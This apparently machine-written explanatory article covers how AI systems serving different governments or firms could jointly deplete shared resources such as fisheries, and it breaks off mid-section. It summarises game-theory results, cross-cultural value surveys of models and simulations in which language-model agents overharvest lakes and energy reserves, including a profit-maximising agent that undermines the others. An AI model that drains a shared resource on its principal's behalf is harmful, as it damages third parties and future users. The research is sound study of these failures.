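# Interoperability between differently aligned AI systems managing shared commons

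## The problem, and the terms needed to state it

Interoperability between differently aligned AI systems is the ability of AI systems that serve different governments or companies to manage something together without ruining it. It matters most when what they manage is shared and can run out. Suppose five states fish the same stock, and each lets an AI system set its catch. All five systems use the same survey of the stock, but one state wants the largest possible catch, another wants steady work for its coastal villages, and a third holds that old fishing rights come first. Even if every system does what its own government wants, the stock can collapse, because no system controls the total catch.

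A fish stock is a common-pool resource, or commons, because many can draw on it, each unit taken leaves less for the others, and keeping anyone out is hard. Rivers, orbits and power supplies can be commons too. The principal of an AI system is the state, company or person on whose behalf it acts. Systems are differently aligned when each serves its principal as intended but they follow different values, norms or instructions. A norm is a shared rule about acceptable behaviour, backed by some response to violations. A sanction is a penalty that others impose on an agent for breaking a norm. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom documented communities that have kept some commons going for generations with norms and sanctions they made themselves.

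The five-state case is still hypothetical. Hunter (2026), in *Integrating AI into fisheries management to improve socio-ecological decision making*, points to a literature review that found AI advancing in monitoring and ecological analysis, with a gap at "control", the rules and measures that directly limit fishing. Prototypes exist, though. Montealegre-Mora, Boettiger and colleagues (2024), in *Using machine learning to inform harvest control rule design*, trained neural networks by trial and error to set the yearly harvest rate for simulated walleye, a freshwater fish, in a model based on lakes in Alberta, Canada. They did this for three different aims:

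- The first aim counted the total weight caught.
- The second raised each year's catch to the power 0.6, which rewards steadiness. Two years of 50 units score about 20.9 together, while a year of 100 followed by a year of nothing scores 15.8.
- The third counted only large, old fish, the kind that trophy anglers want.

The choice of aim also affected which data were useful. Knowing the average weight of a fish helped the trophy policy but was of no real use to the other two. A single manager ran the whole fishery in each simulation, so the study contains no coordination problem. One would arise if three neighbours on the same lake each used a different one of the three networks.

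Governments already have this problem without any AI. Jonassen's *North Atlantic Mackerel Catch Advice More Than Doubles* (2026) lists six coastal parties that fish north-east Atlantic mackerel: Iceland, the Faroe Islands, Norway, the United Kingdom, Greenland and the European Union. Russia fishes it too. The International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES) advises them on how much they can safely catch. According to ICES's *Mackerel (Scomber scombrus) in subareas 1-8 and 14* (2025), the parties have set their quotas unilaterally, and since 2010 catches have exceeded the advice by 39% on average. The quotas declared for 2025 totalled 760,714 tonnes, while the advice was 576,958 tonnes.

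In December 2025 the United Kingdom, Norway, Iceland and the Faroe Islands agreed on a total mackerel catch of 299,010 tonnes for 2026. The UK government's *Agreed record of fisheries consultations* gives their shares as 30.55%, 26.4%, 10.5% and 12%, or 79.45% together. Russia then set its own quota at 22.5% of the same total, as reported in The Brussels Times' *EU-led restrictions slash Russian mackerel catch limits in tough new crackdown* (2026). These shares add up to nearly 102%, not counting any catch by the European Union or Greenland. The European Commission objected that the four-party deal threatened the stock's long-term survival, according to *European Commission warns of ‘irreversible damage’* (2025).

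The stock has since improved. *Industry welcomes mackerel stock increase* (Strong, 2026) reports that ICES doubled its catch advice, to 352,938 tonnes for 2027, but the parties still have no sharing agreement that covers all of them. Mackerel is not an isolated case. *Still no agreement for yellowfin tun allocation* (Bylett, 2026) reports that the countries that fish Atlantic yellowfin tuna have exceeded their catch limit for 12 years running, and that in November 2026 they again failed to agree on how to divide it.

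### A fishery small enough to work out by hand

A simple model of a lake is enough to show how the failures work, even though it leaves out the age structure, bad years and disputed surveys of real fish stocks. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced the lake as part of GovSim, a simulation in which language-model agents share a resource.

The lake holds at most 100 tons of fish and starts full. Each month all the fleets choose their catches at the same time, without seeing one another's choices. Whatever remains then doubles, up to 100 tons. If the stock falls below 5 tons, it collapses and nobody can fish again.

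If h is the stock at the start of a month and x is the combined catch, the fleets leave h − x in the water, which doubles to 2(h − x). The stock does not shrink if 2(h − x) is at least h, so x can be at most h/2. When the lake is full at 100 tons, the fleets can take 50, and the remaining 50 grows back to 100. Taking less gains nothing, because a catch of 40 would leave 60, which could still grow only to 100. Fifty tons is therefore also the most the lake can yield every month, or 10 tons per fleet if five fleets split it equally.

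Overdraw is joint demand above what the resource can supply or regrow. For example, the fleets might want 60 tons a month instead of 50.

| Month | Stock at start | Catch | Left in the lake | After regrowth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 60 | 40 | 80 |
| 2 | 80 | 60 | 20 | 40 |
| 3 | 40 | 40 | 0 | 0 |

They catch 160 tons in all. Fleets that kept to 50 tons a month would have passed that total in the fourth month, and the lake would still have been full.

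The sustainable catch also rises and falls with the stock, which makes mistakes hard to undo. After one month at 60, an overshoot of 10 tons, the lake holds 80 tons and can sustain a catch of only 40. If the fleets see their error and go straight back to 50, which was sustainable before the overshoot, the stock drops from 80 to 60, then to 20, and in the fourth month they empty the lake.

### Serving a principal and cooperating with each other

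Suppose two AI systems manage fishing on the lake. System A's principal believes that partners should share equally. System B's principal believes that shares should follow past catches, 70% of which went to B's fleet. Both systems have the correct figure for the lake's yield, 50 tons. A takes half, or 25 tons, and B takes 70%, or 35 tons. Together they take 60 tons, 10 more than the lake can yield.

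If they hold to those tonnages, the lake is empty in three months, as the table shows. If each instead recalculates its share of the sustainable catch every month, together they still take a fifth more than that catch, so the stock shrinks by 20% a month and drops below 5 tons after fourteen months. Neither system cheated, and if both had followed the same rule, whichever it was, their shares would have added up to exactly 50 tons.

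*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) defines this distinction mathematically. In a delegation game, each principal hands its decisions to an agent, and the agents interact. A control failure occurs when an agent does not act on its principal's preferences. A cooperation failure occurs when the agents do badly together, which can happen even if each acts exactly as its principal would like.

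In their example, two self-driving cars each choose between a motorway and a beachfront road. A car scores 6 if it has the motorway to itself and 3 if both cars take it. It scores 2 if it has the beachfront road to itself and 0 if both take it. The motorway scores higher whatever the other car does, so both cars take it and get 3 each. If one had taken the beachfront road, the average would have been 4. If the passengers have the same preferences as their cars, neither car has a fault to repair.

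The loss in that example is small, but it can be much larger. Sourbut and colleagues proved that there are two-player games with perfectly aligned and fully capable agents in which the loss at the only equilibrium (a set of choices from which no player gains by switching alone) is arbitrarily close to the full difference between everyone getting their best result and everyone getting their worst. They also generated random games and varied individual alignment, collective alignment, individual capability and collective capability one at a time. The principals' welfare rose with each. These games are payoff tables that don't include fish stocks or language models, so the results show that the failure is possible but not how common it is. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) makes the same point informally, arguing that a system may match its specification perfectly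 and still take part in collective dynamics that do harm.

### Three layers of interoperability

Engineers usually call two systems interoperable if they can exchange data. On a commons, interoperability has two further layers: the systems must interpret the data the same way, and their decision rules must be compatible.

Work on the first layer is well advanced. In *Beyond Message Passing*, Yuan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) examined 18 protocols that AI agents use to communicate, including Anthropic's Model Context Protocol and Google's Agent-to-Agent protocol. Most of them handle the delivery and format of messages well but offer much less for settling what a message means. An agent told to book a flight to Springfield will receive the instruction intact, but the protocol has no built-in step for asking which Springfield. Newer designs leave the same gap. The top layer of *Agent-OSI* (2026),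 a proposed architecture for networks of agents, is called "semantic interoperability", but it standardises machine-checkable descriptions of tools and capabilities and leaves deeper agreement on meaning to future research.

A fisheries message can go wrong in the same way. ICES distinguishes landings from catch, which also includes fish thrown back at sea. It put 2005 mackerel landings at 523,897 tonnes and catch at 550,285. If one system reports landings as "total" and another reads the figure as catch, the first layer works because the message arrives intact, but the second fails and the receiving system's catch figure is 26,388 tonnes too low.

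Systems A and B fail at the third layer. They can exchange messages, and they agree on what a ton is, how much is in the lake and how much can be taken sustainably. B could announce its 35 tons in advance, A could ask whether that means 35 tons this month, and B could confirm it. The total would still be 60 unless one of them changed its rule.

Mackerel fishing provides a real example of two incompatible rules. ICES calculated the 2026 catch under several rules, using the same stock assessment and definitions, and the results for these two differ by almost 125,000 tonnes. The first rule gives the spawning stock an even chance of being above its danger limit in 2027. It allows a catch of 174,357 tonnes, which was the official advice. The second reduces the usual target for fishing pressure in proportion to how depleted the stock is. It allows 299,010 tonnes, the same figure that the four governments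 adopted. ICES put the chance of the stock still being below the limit at 50% under the first rule and 57% under the second.

### Self-play and cross-play

A fault in the third layer can stay hidden through extensive testing. In self-play, an agent meets copies of itself or partners it trained with, while in cross-play it meets agents that someone else built independently. When System A plays a copy of itself, each takes 25 tons and the lake stays full. When System B plays a copy of itself, one fleet takes 35 tons and the other takes 15, which also makes 50, so both systems pass. The fault appears only in cross-play, when A meets B and the total reaches 60 tons.

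Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, found this pattern in trained agents. In games with several good outcomes that favoured different players, agents that had cooperated with their training partners did slightly worse with independently trained agents that had the same idea of fairness, and much worse with those that had a different one. A welfare function, which is a formula that ranks outcomes by combining the parties' payoffs, encoded each idea of fairness. The games were very simple and had only two players, who knew each other's payoffs, whereas rival governments may well not know each other's.

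A fisheries ministry can run self-play on its own whenever it likes, but cross-play is harder to arrange because it requires access to the other ministry's system or a good imitation of it.

### Four failures, and two that they resemble

Depletion, the failure in the table, occurs when combined demand exceeds regrowth until the resource is gone. A norm conflict arises when one system's norms forbid or rank lower something that another's require or rank higher. For example, one system must keep its boats in port during spawning, while another must fill its quota by the end of the same month.

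In a bargaining problem, several agreements would benefit everyone, but the parties have opposed preferences over them. Bargaining breaks down when they settle on none of them, which leaves each party with its disagreement point, whatever it gets without a deal. Misprediction is a mistake about what the other side will do. If a system plans its catch expecting its neighbour to take 10 tons, and the neighbour takes 20, they will overdraw the lake.

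The four failures can cause one another. A breakdown in bargaining over shares may well end in depletion, and a misprediction may cause the breakdown. All four can occur between parties that share many goals. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) sorts failures by whether the agents' objectives are identical, overlapping or completely opposed, and systems on a commons normally have overlapping objectives. Each aims to keep the fish from dying out, but they differ over who should catch them, when, and how many.

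These failures differ from disobedience, where a system acts against its own principal. If a government orders a catch of 10 tons and its system takes 15, the government can retrain the system or switch it off. A and B already follow their instructions, so if they were trained to follow them more faithfully, they would still take 25 and 35 tons.

Free-riding is harder to distinguish from the conflict between A and B. Suppose five fleets have agreed to catch 10 tons each, and one takes 20. It gains 10 tons immediately, but the lake then recovers only to 80 tons. The sustainable total falls to 40 tons and each fleet's equal share drops from 10 tons to 8, so the other four fleets bear most of the loss. All five know that keeping to 10 tons was the cooperative behaviour. A and B share no such standard, and their behaviour can be explained without greed. In one game built by Stastny and colleagues,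 no player could gain by failing to coordinate, yet agents with different welfare functions still failed to coordinate.

The distinction matters because a penalty may teach a free-rider to stop, but it punishes an attempt to cooperate when it is aimed at a system that is taking what it regards as its fair share. In another of Stastny and colleagues' games, agents mistook some moves by a partner with a different idea of fairness for cheating, and retaliated.

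Free-riding and a different view of what one is owed can look the same from outside. In August 2026 the North-East Atlantic Fisheries Commission capped Russia's mackerel catch in international waters at 1,495 tonnes and barred other members' vessels from refuelling boats that carry more, The Brussels Times reported. Russia's quota may be free-riding or may reflect a different view of what Russia is owed, and the size of the quota alone doesn't show which.

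## How much models from different countries differ in their values

Systems A and B overdrew the lake because their principals had different ideas of fairness. Models built in different countries could conflict in the same way by default if each held the values of its own country. Researchers have tested whether models do, mostly on Chinese and American ones, and found little support for the idea on general moral values and more on disputed political questions.

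Values can enter a working system at five points:

- Developers train a language model on a huge body of text, and the mix of languages and countries in that text shapes what it learns.
- In post-training they adjust its behaviour, often with people's ratings of its answers, and both the raters and the written guidelines bring values with them.
- The law may require certain values. China's internet regulator issued a rule in 2023 that requires Chinese models to embed socialist values, as Haslett, Huang and colleagues note in *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025). In the United States, they write, the people who run the companies decide what counts as harm.
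- The language of the prompt can change the answer.
- The deployer, such as a fisheries ministry, can tell the model whose interests to serve and which rules to follow.

A deployer inherits the effects of a model's training data, post-training and legal requirements, but chooses the language and writes the instructions. Two ministries can therefore make the same model behave differently.

### Twenty models and two surveys

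Haslett and colleagues gave ten Chinese and ten American models two questionnaires that people in both countries had already filled in. The Moral Foundations Questionnaire has 36 statements about care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity, and respondents rate how well each one describes them. The World Values Survey is an international poll, and the researchers used 19 of its questions about whether acts such as divorce or euthanasia are ever justifiable.

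To compare a model with a person, they treated each set of answers as a list of numbers, rescaled each list to an average of zero and a standard spread, and computed the cosine similarity of the two lists. Cosine similarity is the sum of the products of matching entries, divided by the product of the lists' lengths, where a list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. It is 1 if the lists have the same pattern, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite.

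The rescaling can change the similarity score a great deal. Suppose Ann rates loyalty, care and equality at 5, 4 and 3, and Bo rates them at 3, 2 and 1. Bo uses lower numbers but has the same priorities, so their similarity after rescaling is exactly 1. Cy answers 3, 4 and 5, which reverses Ann's priorities. Rescaling lowers the similarity between Ann and Cy from 0.92, which would make them look almost alike, to −1.

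All twenty models answered more like Americans than like Chinese people. On the World Values Survey questions, the models' similarity to Chinese respondents was .30 lower than to American respondents, even though the models answered in Chinese for the Chinese comparison. The country where a model was built made little difference to this gap. The interaction between the gap and a model's origin was .03, which implies a gap of about .285 for Chinese models and .315 for American ones. On the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, the researchers found no sign that origin affected the gap.

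The World Values Survey result is more informative than the Moral Foundations Questionnaire result. The questionnaire distinguishes poorly between the Chinese and American publics, since the average Chinese answers were slightly closer to those of individual Americans than to those of individual Chinese people. Much of the World Values Survey gap came from four questions. Chinese respondents found homosexuality and casual sex less justifiable than Americans did, and corporal punishment and wrongly claiming state benefits more justifiable. The models' answers were closer to the American ones. Of the four questions, only the one about benefits has much to do with taking from a shared resource.

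Haslett and colleagues can only guess at the causes, because the companies don't publish their training data. One possible cause is that about half the text on the web is in English. OpenAI has also alleged that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, trained on the output of OpenAI's models, which could pass on their values. Post-training usually aims to make models harmless, and this may push them towards the American pattern on care. American respondents rated care above every other dimension, while Chinese respondents rated it average.

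The researchers also varied the language of the survey and told some models that they were Chinese or American. On the World Values Survey questions, similarity rose by .042 when the language matched the respondents' country, by .038 when the stated nationality matched, and by .008 when the model's origin matched. These effects are all small compared with .30, but language and stated nationality each had about five times the effect of origin, and a deployer controls both.

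All twenty models have since been superseded, so the exact figures say little about the systems that a government would install today.

### Studies that did find a difference

Other tests have given different results. Haslett and colleagues describe an earlier comparison of four models, in which the American models gave individualist answers and the Chinese models gave collectivist ones. The only human comparison group in that study was 30 Chinese university students.

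*Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026) prompted each model in its "native" language and scored it on Geert Hofstede's dimensions for comparing national cultures. Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, matched Chinese values on every dimension. DeepSeek did not, and it scored highest of all the models on indulgence. Taken together, the two came close to Chinese values, but a government installing only one of them could not rely on the combined result.

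Models from different countries can also differ in the opposite way from the people of those countries. *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms* (2026) compared Chinese and American models on tasks from cultural psychology. East Asians tend to group things by how they relate, such as a cow with grass rather than with a chicken, but the American models did this more than the Chinese ones. The Chinese model was also more likely to treat a big smile as ideal, which is usually an American preference. Chinese and American models may well behave differently, therefore, without either resembling the public in its home country.

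Chinese models tend to know more about China than American ones do. *The performances of the Chinese and U.S. Large Language Models* (2026) found that they generally did better on questions about Chinese history, literature and poetry. But a model can know a country's customs well and still rank outcomes differently from the people who live there.

### Contested political questions

The clearest differences by origin concern geopolitics. In *Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2025) questioned five Chinese models, five American models and one European model about seven disputes between the United States and China. They asked each question in English and Mandarin, using two opposite wordings. For example, one version proposed that an American commitment to defend Taiwan would do more to preserve stability than to undermine it, and the other swapped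 "preserve" and "undermine". They repeated each version 64 times per model, collecting 19,712 responses in total.

The opposite wordings guard against models that agree with everything. The researchers scored each answer from −2 (most pro-China) to +2 (most pro-US), so a model that agrees with both versions averages zero. The European model, Mistral Small, agreed with statements more readily than any other model. It scored as neutral, but could have looked biased if the researchers had used only one wording.

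The five Chinese models averaged −0.75, and all scored below zero. The American models averaged +0.12 and ranged from −0.28 to +0.52. Topic accounted for 9.20% of the variation in responses, the developer's country for 9.11% and the language of the question for 8.79%. Much of the remaining variation came from differences between models from the same country.

All eleven models gave more pro-China answers in Mandarin than in English, by 0.84 points on average. The shift in Portuguese was only 0.12 points, so using a language other than English explains little of the effect.

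The gap between Chinese and American models varied widely by topic:

| Topic | Chinese models | American models | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dollar dominance and BRICS | −1.16 | −1.02 | 0.14 |
| Trade and tariffs | −0.77 | −0.39 | 0.38 |
| Technology and semiconductors | +0.03 | +0.87 | 0.84 |
| Belt and Road Initiative | −0.72 | +0.23 | 0.95 |
| South China Sea | −0.94 | +0.14 | 1.08 |
| Xinjiang | −0.99 | +0.19 | 1.18 |
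| Taiwan | −0.68 | +0.82 | 1.50 |

The South China Sea is the row that matters most for a commons, because it is a major fishing ground as well as a disputed territory. A Chinese model and an American model might agree on general rules for dividing a catch but disagree about whose waters the fish are in. This is an extrapolation, since Guey and colleagues asked models for opinions and did not have them set quotas.

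They also ran the same test, in English only, on general cultural questions, such as whether tradition matters more than individual autonomy. Every model leaned towards autonomy. This agrees with the result of Haslett and colleagues, who used older models and a different method. The study included only one model from most developers, so it can't separate the effect of country from that of company.

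### Telling a model where the user lives

*When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tested models' advice instead of their opinions. Three American models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) answered ten personal dilemmas, such as whether to accept an arranged marriage, for users from ten countries. Two other AI models scored the 840 answers from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist).

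On average, the models' advice was 0.76 points more individualist than answers to the World Values Survey in the user's own country. The gap was 1.85 points for Nigeria. But the models treated Japanese users as more group-minded than surveys show them to be. The exact sizes are somewhat uncertain, because a single survey question on divorce was used to represent a whole country's view of arranged marriage, and advice scores and survey answers are not really on the same scale.

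Comparisons between prompts avoid that problem. The advice averaged 3.95 when the prompt was in Mandarin and named no country. It fell to 3.50 when the user added that they came from China, and it was also 3.50 when an English prompt included the same statement. For Chinese users, then, the whole difference came from the stated country rather than the language.

Across the other countries, language sometimes affected the advice, but not in a consistent direction. When the country was already stated, using the user's own language made Claude's advice more collectivist and Gemini's more individualist, while GPT-5.4 showed no clear change. These differences between models are tentative because the comparison used ten dilemmas and machine translation.

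### How language changes cooperation

A model managing a commons has to make decisions as well as express opinions. The closest evidence on how models decide comes from social dilemmas, games where each player gains by being selfish but everyone does better if all cooperate.

In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) had five models play the prisoner's dilemma against copies of themselves. In this game, two players each receive a penalty of 2 if both cooperate and 6 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets no penalty and the other player gets 10. Each model played ten-round games in five languages, with the penalties multiplied by one of ten factors.

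Language alone explained 1.5% of the variation in cooperation rates, while the choice of model explained 45.4%. The interaction between model and language explained another 17.0%, so changing the language often affected cooperation, but in different ways for different models.

Part of this may be an accident of translation. Han and colleagues warn that their Arabic and Chinese prompts listed penalties but told the players to maximise a reward. They therefore treat the five versions as five different prompts, and don't attribute the differences to language alone. The English, French and Vietnamese versions did not have this fault. With the original penalties, the models cooperated at these rates:

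| Model | English | French | Vietnamese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 44% | 37% | 26% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 86% | 55% | 50% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 74% | 78% | 81% |
| Qwen3 235B | 42% | 37% | 45% |
| Grok 4.20 | 88% | 80% | 99% |

A ministry that switched from English to Vietnamese would have made GPT much less cooperative and Grok more so.

This is a useful check on an earlier result from several of the same researchers. Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (*Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, 2025) used a public goods game, which is closer to a commons because each player's payoff depends on what the whole group does. Three players each keep 10 units or contribute them to a pool, which is multiplied by up to 2.9 and divided equally. At 2.9, a player who contributes 10 units gets back only 9.67 of them, so contributing always leaves the individual worse off than keeping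 the units, but if all three contribute, each gains 19.

Huynh and colleagues report more cooperation in English than in Vietnamese, with gaps of up to 29 percentage points. But one of their three models, Mistral Large, behaved almost identically in both languages when they told it to be cooperative. They also contradict themselves about which language had the most unconditional defection in a separate set of prisoner's dilemma games, naming Arabic in the main text and English in the appendix. These findings and the table above give little reason to think that any one language makes models in general more selfish.

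Language still affects agents' choices when they can talk to each other. In *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025) let pairs of agents exchange a message before each move. In the prisoner's dilemma, talking generally made Llama 4 Maverick more cooperative in English and Arabic but less so in Vietnamese, and it made GPT-4o slightly less cooperative in all three languages.

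They also tested a simple bargaining game in which both players gain by choosing the same option but each prefers a different one. Llama's pattern was roughly reversed in this game. Talking helped or made no difference in Vietnamese, and often hurt slightly in English and Arabic. This game's results were noisy, but they don't support the idea that a shared channel is enough to produce agreement.

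### Whether survey answers predict conduct

None of these studies gave the same models both a values survey and a resource to manage, so the link between the two is untested. The limited indirect evidence suggests that survey answers are a weak guide to behavior. The models that Haslett and colleagues surveyed all leaned the same way, but the four American models in the table above cooperated at rates from 44% to 88% in English. The two studies used different versions of the models, so the comparison is loose.

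Direct questions may also hide differences that would appear in practice. Powdthavee (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?*, asked six models in nine languages, from Danish to Bengali, how acceptable certain acts were. When a question named the institution at stake, such as one about an informal payment to an official for a permit, the answers varied across languages no more than they did for private matters such as deceiving a friend. The answers varied more than for private matters when a story only implied that an institution was failing.

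Powdthavee suggests that safety training makes models react to words like "government official" with the same standard answer in every language. The evidence is thin, because the direct comparison between explicit and implied versions was not statistically significant (p = .086). If the suggestion is right, a system that sets fishing quotas may not give that standard answer, because it will mostly see fish stock estimates and catch reports, not questions about whether overfishing is wrong.

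Instructions can also have the opposite of their intended effect. In an experiment by Han and colleagues, Qwen cooperated 7% of the time when told "You are cooperative" and 80% of the time when told "You are selfish". The game's story was a criminal interrogation, so the researchers think Qwen most likely took "cooperative" to mean helpful to the police.

Grok cooperated 27% of the time when the penalties were a hundredth of the original and 91% when they were double, even though multiplying every penalty by the same number leaves the incentives unchanged. A ministry would make the same kind of change if it switched its catch figures from tonnes to thousands of tonnes.

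### Politics, instructions and the choice of model

These results fit the view that nationally deployed systems will differ more on contested political questions than on general morality. Guey and colleagues found a wide gap on Taiwan but no split by country on tradition and autonomy. The main evidence against this view is that Qwen closely matched Chinese values on Hofstede's dimensions, though DeepSeek did not.

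Deployers' instructions may plausibly matter more than general values, but this has been tested less. In the surveys, a one-line nationality in the prompt had more effect than a model's origin, and one sentence about the user's country moved the advice for Chinese users by almost half a point. None of these studies tested instructions as specific as a real ministry would write, such as an order to hold out for 70% of the catch. Such an order could produce the clash between A and B even if both ran on the same model. The mackerel dispute also supports the view that instructions matter more, since Norway, Iceland, the Faroe Islands and the United Kingdom are culturally close and still spent years setting incompatible quotas.

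In the prisoner's dilemma, the choice of model explained far more of the variation in play than language did, and the four American models differed widely from one another. Two governments could therefore give identical instructions, buy from two companies in the same country, and get systems that behave differently. The results don't show how such systems would treat each other, because Han and colleagues only paired each model with a copy of itself.

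## How a shared resource runs out when unlike agents draw on it

A shared resource can run out even if some users hold back, because others can take what those users leave. The others may be greedy or, like Systems A and B, may take only what they consider their fair share.

Suppose four of the five fleets on the lake take 15 tons a month each, and the fifth takes 10, which the lake could sustain if every fleet took that much. In the first month they catch 70 tons, and the remaining 30 double to 60. That is less than the 70 tons they want, so they empty the lake in the second month. The fifth fleet can't save the lake by fishing less, because even if it stays in port, the other four catch 60 tons a month and empty the lake in the third month.

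Holding back also leaves the restrained fleet with fewer fish. The totals below assume that when the fleets want more fish than are available, they split the available fish in proportion to how much each wanted.

| Fifth fleet's monthly catch | Its total catch | Total for each other fleet | Lake empty in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 tons | 25 tons | 25 tons | Month 2 |
| 10 tons | 18.6 tons | 27.9 tons | Month 2 |
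| 0 tons | 0 tons | 40 tons | Month 3 |

### How restraint unravels

The overfishing may start with a single fleet. If one fleet raises its catch to 15 tons, the other four can still keep the lake full by cutting theirs to 8.75 tons each, because 15 + 4 × 8.75 = 50. If a second fleet also takes 15 tons, the remaining three have to cut to 6.67 tons each. If a third does, the last two have to cut to 2.5 tons each. If a fourth does, those four fleets take 60 tons, and the fifth can't bring the total down to 50 even by not fishing at all. Each time a fleet stops limiting its catch, the fleets still limiting theirs have to cut further, which gives them more reason to stop too.

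Whether the first fleet gains from overfishing depends on how the others respond. If they reduce their catch to compensate, it catches 180 tons in a year and they catch 105 each. If they keep to 10 tons a month, the lake is empty in the fourth month, and the first fleet catches only 53 tons instead of 120. A fleet that looks a year ahead and expects the others to keep to 10 tons therefore has no reason to overfish. A fleet that looks only five months ahead does have a reason, because it would catch 53 tons instead of 50. So does a fleet that expects the others to overfish anyway, as the table shows.

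### Copies of a single model

In 2024, most language models could not sustain the fish stock in this lake. In each run of GovSim, Piatti and colleagues had five copies of one model fish the lake. After each month's fishing, the agents saw how much everyone had caught and could discuss it. The researchers also used a pasture and a polluted river with the same arithmetic, and ran each model five times on each of the three resources.

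The best model, GPT-4o, made the resource last the full 12 months in 53% of runs. Claude 3 Opus did so in 47%, GPT-4-turbo in 40%, Qwen-110B in 20% and GPT-4 in 7%. The remaining, weaker models never did.

Conversation reduced overuse, which rose by about 22% when the researchers stopped the four most successful models from talking. A reminder based on the question "What if everybody does that?" helped even more, making the resource last four months longer on average. But the reminder also stated the largest sustainable catch, so it may have helped with the arithmetic as much as with the ethics. Many of the models needed that help. When they had to choose a catch without discussion, even the best chose a sustainable one no more than 30% of the time.

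Newer models cope better when fish are plentiful. Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, ran a version of the fishery with eight of them, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini. Each agent needed seven tons a month from its catch and savings, and dropped out for good if the two together fell short. When the lake could yield 50 tons a month and the agents needed 35 in total, 72.5% of runs lasted 12 months.

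Rehm then shrank the lake's capacity from 100 tons to 65 over the course of the run. The average yield still matched what the five agents needed, provided they saved in the early months. Only 20% of these runs lasted, and all five agents survived in 5%. In these runs, the agents could talk but could not make binding rules.

### The point where depletion begins

In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) looked for the exact point at which agents start to deplete a resource. Their four agents acted as electricity users who generated some of their own power. Each was 2.75 kilowatt-hours (kWh) short every night, so together they needed 11 kWh from a shared reserve.

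The reserve could hold 60 kWh and grew back like a fish stock. When it held S kWh, it gained rS(1 − S/K) kWh a day, where K is its capacity and r is its growth rate. This gain peaks at rK/4, when the reserve is half full. At r = 0.733 the reserve could regain up to 11 kWh a day, the amount the agents wanted. At r = 0.611 it could regain only up to 9.17 kWh.

Each run lasted 24 rounds and used four copies of GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite or Grok 4.3. The agents couldn't talk to each other. Their instructions told them to keep their own power on and warned that heavy use of the reserve could reduce everyone's future supply, but did not ask them to protect it.

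Across 180 runs, all three models behaved similarly. When the reserve could match demand, they almost never let it fall below half full. When it could regain only 9.17 kWh, they emptied or nearly emptied it in 29 of 30 runs. Each agent used 10 kWh a night, and if all four had cut this by about 5%, the reserve would have held roughly steady. The agents bore the cost themselves, since they bought at least 93% of their backup electricity from the grid in the second half of the run.

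Self-interest alone does not explain this result. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated what purely self-interested planners would do in the agents' position if they cared more or less about the future. Planners who valued each round at 95% of the one before preserved the reserve, while those who valued it at 90% ran it down about as far as the models did. Electricity ten rounds away counts for 60% as much as electricity now at the 95% rate, and 35% as much at the 90% rate.

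The models therefore behaved much like the fleet that looks only five months ahead. The researchers point out that poor planning, a poor grasp of how the reserve regrows, or a failure to coordinate would produce the same behavior. More reasoning effort cut Gemini's average shortfall below the half-full mark from 45.5% to 10.2%, but made no clear difference for GPT or Grok.

### Adding an agent that takes more

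The agents in each of those groups were identical, so a commons can fail without any difference in values. Piatti and colleagues also let four GPT-4o agents settle into a pattern for three months, then added a fifth that was told to maximise its own profit and knew nothing about the earlier months. The survival rate fell from 53% to 33%. In some runs, the four persuaded the newcomer to catch less.

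For Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, the difference was in the models themselves. Five copies of GPT-4o-mini took 20 tons each and emptied the lake in the first month, while five copies of DeepSeek-V3 kept it going all year. The researchers then mixed the two:

| DeepSeek-V3 agents | GPT-4o-mini agents | Average survival |
|---|---|---|
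| 4 | 1 | 12 months |
| 3 | 2 | 6.3 months |
| 2 | 3 | 1 month |
| 1 | 4 | 1.3 months |

In one conversation, a DeepSeek agent proposed a limit of 10 tons each, and a GPT-4o-mini agent that had just taken 20 tons agreed at once. But the agents fished before they first talked, and with three or more GPT-4o-mini agents, the damage was done by then.

Groups made up mostly of agents that could sustain the lake did not always do so. Five GPT-4-turbo agents could keep the lake full, but when a GPT-4o-mini agent replaced one of them, it lasted only 3.7 months.

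Each mixture had only a few runs, and the two models seem to have differed more in skill than in values. GPT-4o-mini did not object to the limit once someone had stated it. A system told to hold out for a larger share might well refuse the same proposal. Curvo and colleagues also gave the instructions in Japanese, which they thought might encourage cooperation, and found no significant difference.

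### A river and an orchard

*OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest test so far of unlike models on a shared resource. It introduces two games in which five agents move around a map, each seeing only the part near it. Each agent scores only for the apples it eats and can't communicate with the others.

In the first game, OpenCleanup, apples grow only while a shared river is clean enough. Cleaning takes time that an agent could spend eating. To make a cleaning tool, an agent must pick up two basic tools in the right order, and only seven of the 16 possible ordered pairs work. Each working pair affects only certain kinds of waste. The seven effects can be assigned to pairs in 57,657,600 ways (16 × 15 × ... × 10), so the agents must find the working pairs by experiment.

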